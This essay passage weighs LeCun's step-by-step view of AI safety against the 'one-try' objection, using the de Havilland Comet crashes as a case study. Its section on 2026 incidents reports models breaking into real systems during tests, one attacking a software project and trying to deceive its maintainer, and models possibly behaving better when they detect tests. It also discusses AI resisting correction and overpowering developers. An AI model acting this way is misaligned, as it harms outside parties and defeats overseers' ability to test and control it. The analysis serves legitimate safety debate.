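Byrnes found these problems by reading about a machine that nobody had built, so at least some safety work can start that early. But he has not solved them, and after years of work he claimed only "more than zero progress." LeCun had said all along that imagining failures is the easy part. The solution may well need a working system to test it on. AMI Labs is now trying to build one, so even by LeCun's standard it is time to start working on the intrinsic cost.

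## Can AI be made safe step by step, as aircraft were?

LeCun expects developers to find and fix the flaws in a design like his by building and testing it. In a 2023 post on X, he wrote that every new technology develops this way. Engineers make a prototype and try it on a small scale, then release it to a limited number of people, fix the problems and release it more widely. At that point governments regulate it and set safety standards.

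LeCun gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that human-level AI is "not going to be an event," because nobody will discover a secret and switch on a finished machine. He expected developers to first build a system that has all the characteristics of human intelligence, but at the level of a cat or a parrot. As they make it smarter, he said, they will learn how to build guardrails for it. When a guardrail is wrong and the system does something unexpected, they will correct it.

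He also asked whether General Electric or Snecma, a French engine maker, had a separate group for turbojet safety, and answered that they did not, because a better turbojet is also a safer one. This helps explain why he had so little sympathy two months later when OpenAI lost a separate safety team. But the aircraft industry does separate designing from checking. European rules require companies that design engines to have someone independent check that the design meets the safety requirements. And when the first jet airliner started breaking up in the air, someone other than its manufacturer ran the investigation.

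### The de Havilland Comet

That airliner was the Comet. It was built by the British company de Havilland and began carrying passengers in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its other Comets. Investigators could not find the cause but suspected a fire, so engineers made dozens of changes and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

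Britain then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, where Griffith had studied cracks, put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water. Investigators pumped water in and out to imitate the change in cabin pressure on each flight. The cabin tore open beside a cutout in its wall after about 3,000 real and simulated flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes a small crack grow until the metal breaks. Wreckage that the Royal Navy had raised from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure. De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skins and rounder windows, and in October 1958 the Comet 4 became the first jet to carry paying passengers across the Atlantic.

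Much of this supports LeCun. Nobody worked out in advance how to make jet airliners safe, and engineers found the problem using a real aircraft. But their first repair was wrong, and 21 people died before they learned that.

De Havilland had also tested the cabin before the crashes. A test section had survived many thousands of pressure cycles, far more than either of the lost aircraft. But engineers had earlier put that section under about twice the normal pressure, which strengthened the metal where cracks would start. They did not realise that this had made the section tougher than the aircraft the company sold.

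Engineers could recover from these mistakes because each crash killed only the people on board, and others could investigate. The failures were obvious, investigators could study the wreckage, and a cabin tested in a tank behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But when LeCun made the jet comparison to TIME in 2023, the magazine added a note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

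### The one-try objection

Writers on LessWrong had argued well before LeCun's reply to Leike that this kind of learning would not be possible with superhuman AI. Their "one-try" objection is that the first serious failure of such a system could be irreversible.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared testing a powerful AI system to trying out a dictator in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator and first tries him out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands the army. Developers have the same problem with an AI system that could overpower them. They can test it before it has the opportunity, or test weaker systems, but the first real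 test comes when it has the opportunity.

Soares thought a good theory of how AI systems think would help but might still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would send a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light off course. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

The objection applies even if AI improves gradually. At some point a system may become able to resist correction, and developers may not know when they have reached that point.

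LeCun had a similar argument with Yudkowsky in 2023, which Mowshowitz collected. LeCun compared superhuman AI to corporations, which people already control through law. Yudkowsky doubted that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way, and said it was not clear that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant "in every dimension" than the mathematician John von Neumann. One reader pointed to the East India companies, which took over parts of the world. Corporate law did improve by correcting failures, as LeCun would expect, but the correction took generations to reach the people those companies ruled.

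*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a LessWrong post written more than a year after LeCun's reply, argues that even an easy alignment problem could be fatal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot had no reason to think of brakes, because pumps do not need them, and he is said to have driven his vehicle into a wall. He could have added brakes afterwards. A company that aligns one AI system and then builds a much more capable one might also find that its methods need only a small fix, but lose control of the new system before it can make that fix.

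### LeCun's answers

LeCun told TIME that the one-try objection describes something nobody would do. He compared it to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping all the tests and putting a thousand people on board. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a shorter version of his argument: "if you realize it’s not safe, you just don’t build it." In a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, LeCun argued that people able to build a superintelligent machine could also give it good objectives (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*).

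These are good answers to anyone who thinks developers will skip testing. Soares worries instead that developers will test an AI, wrongly conclude from the results that it is safe, and release it, as de Havilland did with the Comet.

Mowshowitz took LeCun's promise not to deploy unsafe systems to mean he saw no risk. A commenter objected that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat," and that the first at least gives people a reason to look for danger. Another LessWrong user thought people there were "less charitable than they could be" to a co-inventor of deep learning who had a rough plan for safety. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* calls him "articulate / thoughtful" but disagrees with some of what he said.

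One of LeCun's defenders asked whether people dismissed his step-by-step approach because they expected AI to improve very quickly. That is probably a large part of the reason for many of them. LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more," and has called a sudden takeoff "utterly impossible." A commenter who also doubted the most sudden scenarios still put the chance of a takeoff lasting only months at over 10%.

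Other readers made LeCun's case with better examples than his. One replied to the steam engine post that developers will train many smaller systems before a superhuman one, and that a new kind of failure is possible at each step but not necessarily likely. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the Wright brothers, who are sometimes cited as engineers who solved steering before adding power, mostly worked on building better gliders. When the published data proved wrong, they collected their own, and once their gliders flew well enough, they solved steering quickly. The brothers also practised over sand, where they could survive a crash.

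How much small steps help depends on how the risk changes from one step to the next. Suppose each generation of AI has a 1% chance of an irreversible failure. Over 50 generations, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. LeCun used the same formula for errors in long answers, and here too it assumes that nobody learns anything along the way. If developers learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, the total stays below 2% however many generations there are. If the risk doubles each time because the systems are more capable, the total passes 50% at the sixth generation. LeCun expects something like the falling risk, and Soares something like the rising risk. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

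Time matters as well. The Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic four and a half years after the Naples crash. At its current rate, METR's time horizon for AI would double about 15 times in that period. The comparison exaggerates the problem because software is much quicker to change than an airliner, but understanding why a model did something can take longer than changing the model.

LeCun also told Fridman that if one AI system goes rogue, people can use good ones against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI." This could work well against a system built by a criminal or a hostile government, but it would work less well if the defending systems had the same fault as the rogue one, which is possible when companies train their models in similar ways. The Comets, for example, all had the same cabin design, so having more of them gave no protection against metal fatigue.

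### Would competitors wait?

LeCun thinks no company will get far ahead of the others, because breakthroughs spread quickly. He reminded Fridman that within three months other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He finds this reassuring because no single system could then dominate the rest. But if rivals can catch up that quickly, a company that stops for three months to fix a safety problem may lose its lead. The steam engine post gives this as a second way to fail, in which a company knows how to align its system but skips the work because a rival is close behind.

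Stopping hurt de Havilland commercially. The Boeing 707 began flying the Atlantic about three weeks after the Comet 4 and sold far better. Passengers benefited, though, because Boeing could learn from the British investigation. De Havilland had little choice about stopping, since the government would not let the aircraft fly.

### Models that left their tests

In 2026, AI companies had failures of their own to learn from. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide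 what they had done.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). In one of its tests that July, a Claude model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had run the test with internet access and with some of the model's safeguards turned off.

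OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now does its most advanced training without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for the next stage.

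LeCun blames the year's other incidents, like the Hugging Face hack, on poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. He has some support inside OpenAI, where one safety researcher sees a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers (Forlini, 2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*).

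On LeCun's reading, these were ordinary engineering faults. People noticed them, published what happened and improved the containment, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the UK institute repeated its test. Software also doesn't need to be clever to end up where it shouldn't be. In 1988 a short program by the student Robert Morris spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended.

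Better containment can prevent damage, but it does not explain why the models behaved as they did or change that behaviour. The UK institute repeated the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret because their outputs mentioned being tested more often. The models may be better behaved in general, or only when the input looks like a test, like Bob in front of the townspeople. De Havilland's engineers had a similar problem because their test section did not represent the aircraft, but the section could not detect that it was being tested.

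The incidents also count against LeCun's confidence that developers will take sensible precautions. In a 2019 debate with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, he wrote that the danger mattered only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines and still be "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards." In 2026 he called OpenAI's sandboxes "horribly designed." If leading companies make mistakes he considers basic with systems he considers unintelligent, it is hard to see why he expects them to do better with more capable ones.

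None of these cases tests the one-try objection directly, because in all of them people kept the ability to stop the models. They do show that some of the problems Leike listed arrived before LeCun's cat-like design. They also show that a company will sometimes stop, at least for 11 days, but not how long it would stop if repairs took a year and its competitors carried on.

### Standards, slowdowns and a treaty

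If anything, LeCun has become more confident about safety. 박 reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He argued against slowing development, again because he expects AI to improve gradually. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In 2024 he had told Fridman that critics were right to call LLMs uncontrollable. His emphasis has changed, but the two statements are compatible, because fine-tuning can make a model safer without making it fully controllable.

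He also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would wipe out humanity. That is a good reason to describe the risk carefully, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

LeCun's condition about proper standards leaves open who should set them. In 2023 he said that governments do this once a technology is in wide use. Chatbots have been in wide use for some time. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wants something stricter, and he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The nuclear industry also learns from its failures, but because a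 single accident can be so bad, an operator has to show that a plant is safe before starting it up. OpenAI's new safety cases follow the same idea, except that the company sets its own requirements.

In June 2026, LeCun used the jet comparison again, this time against a treaty on superintelligence. The history of aviation only partly supports him. A 1919 treaty already required aircraft flying between countries to have certificates of airworthiness. A 1944 treaty required governments to investigate certain accidents involving foreign aircraft. Its members agreed on common standards for these investigations in 1951, a year before the Comet carried its first passengers. LeCun could reply that these treaties dealt with aircraft that already existed and did not stop anyone from building faster ones, while a treaty on superintelligence might forbid building it at all. The comparison is therefore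 a reasonable argument against a ban, but a poor one against agreeing in advance on how to certify AI systems and investigate their failures.
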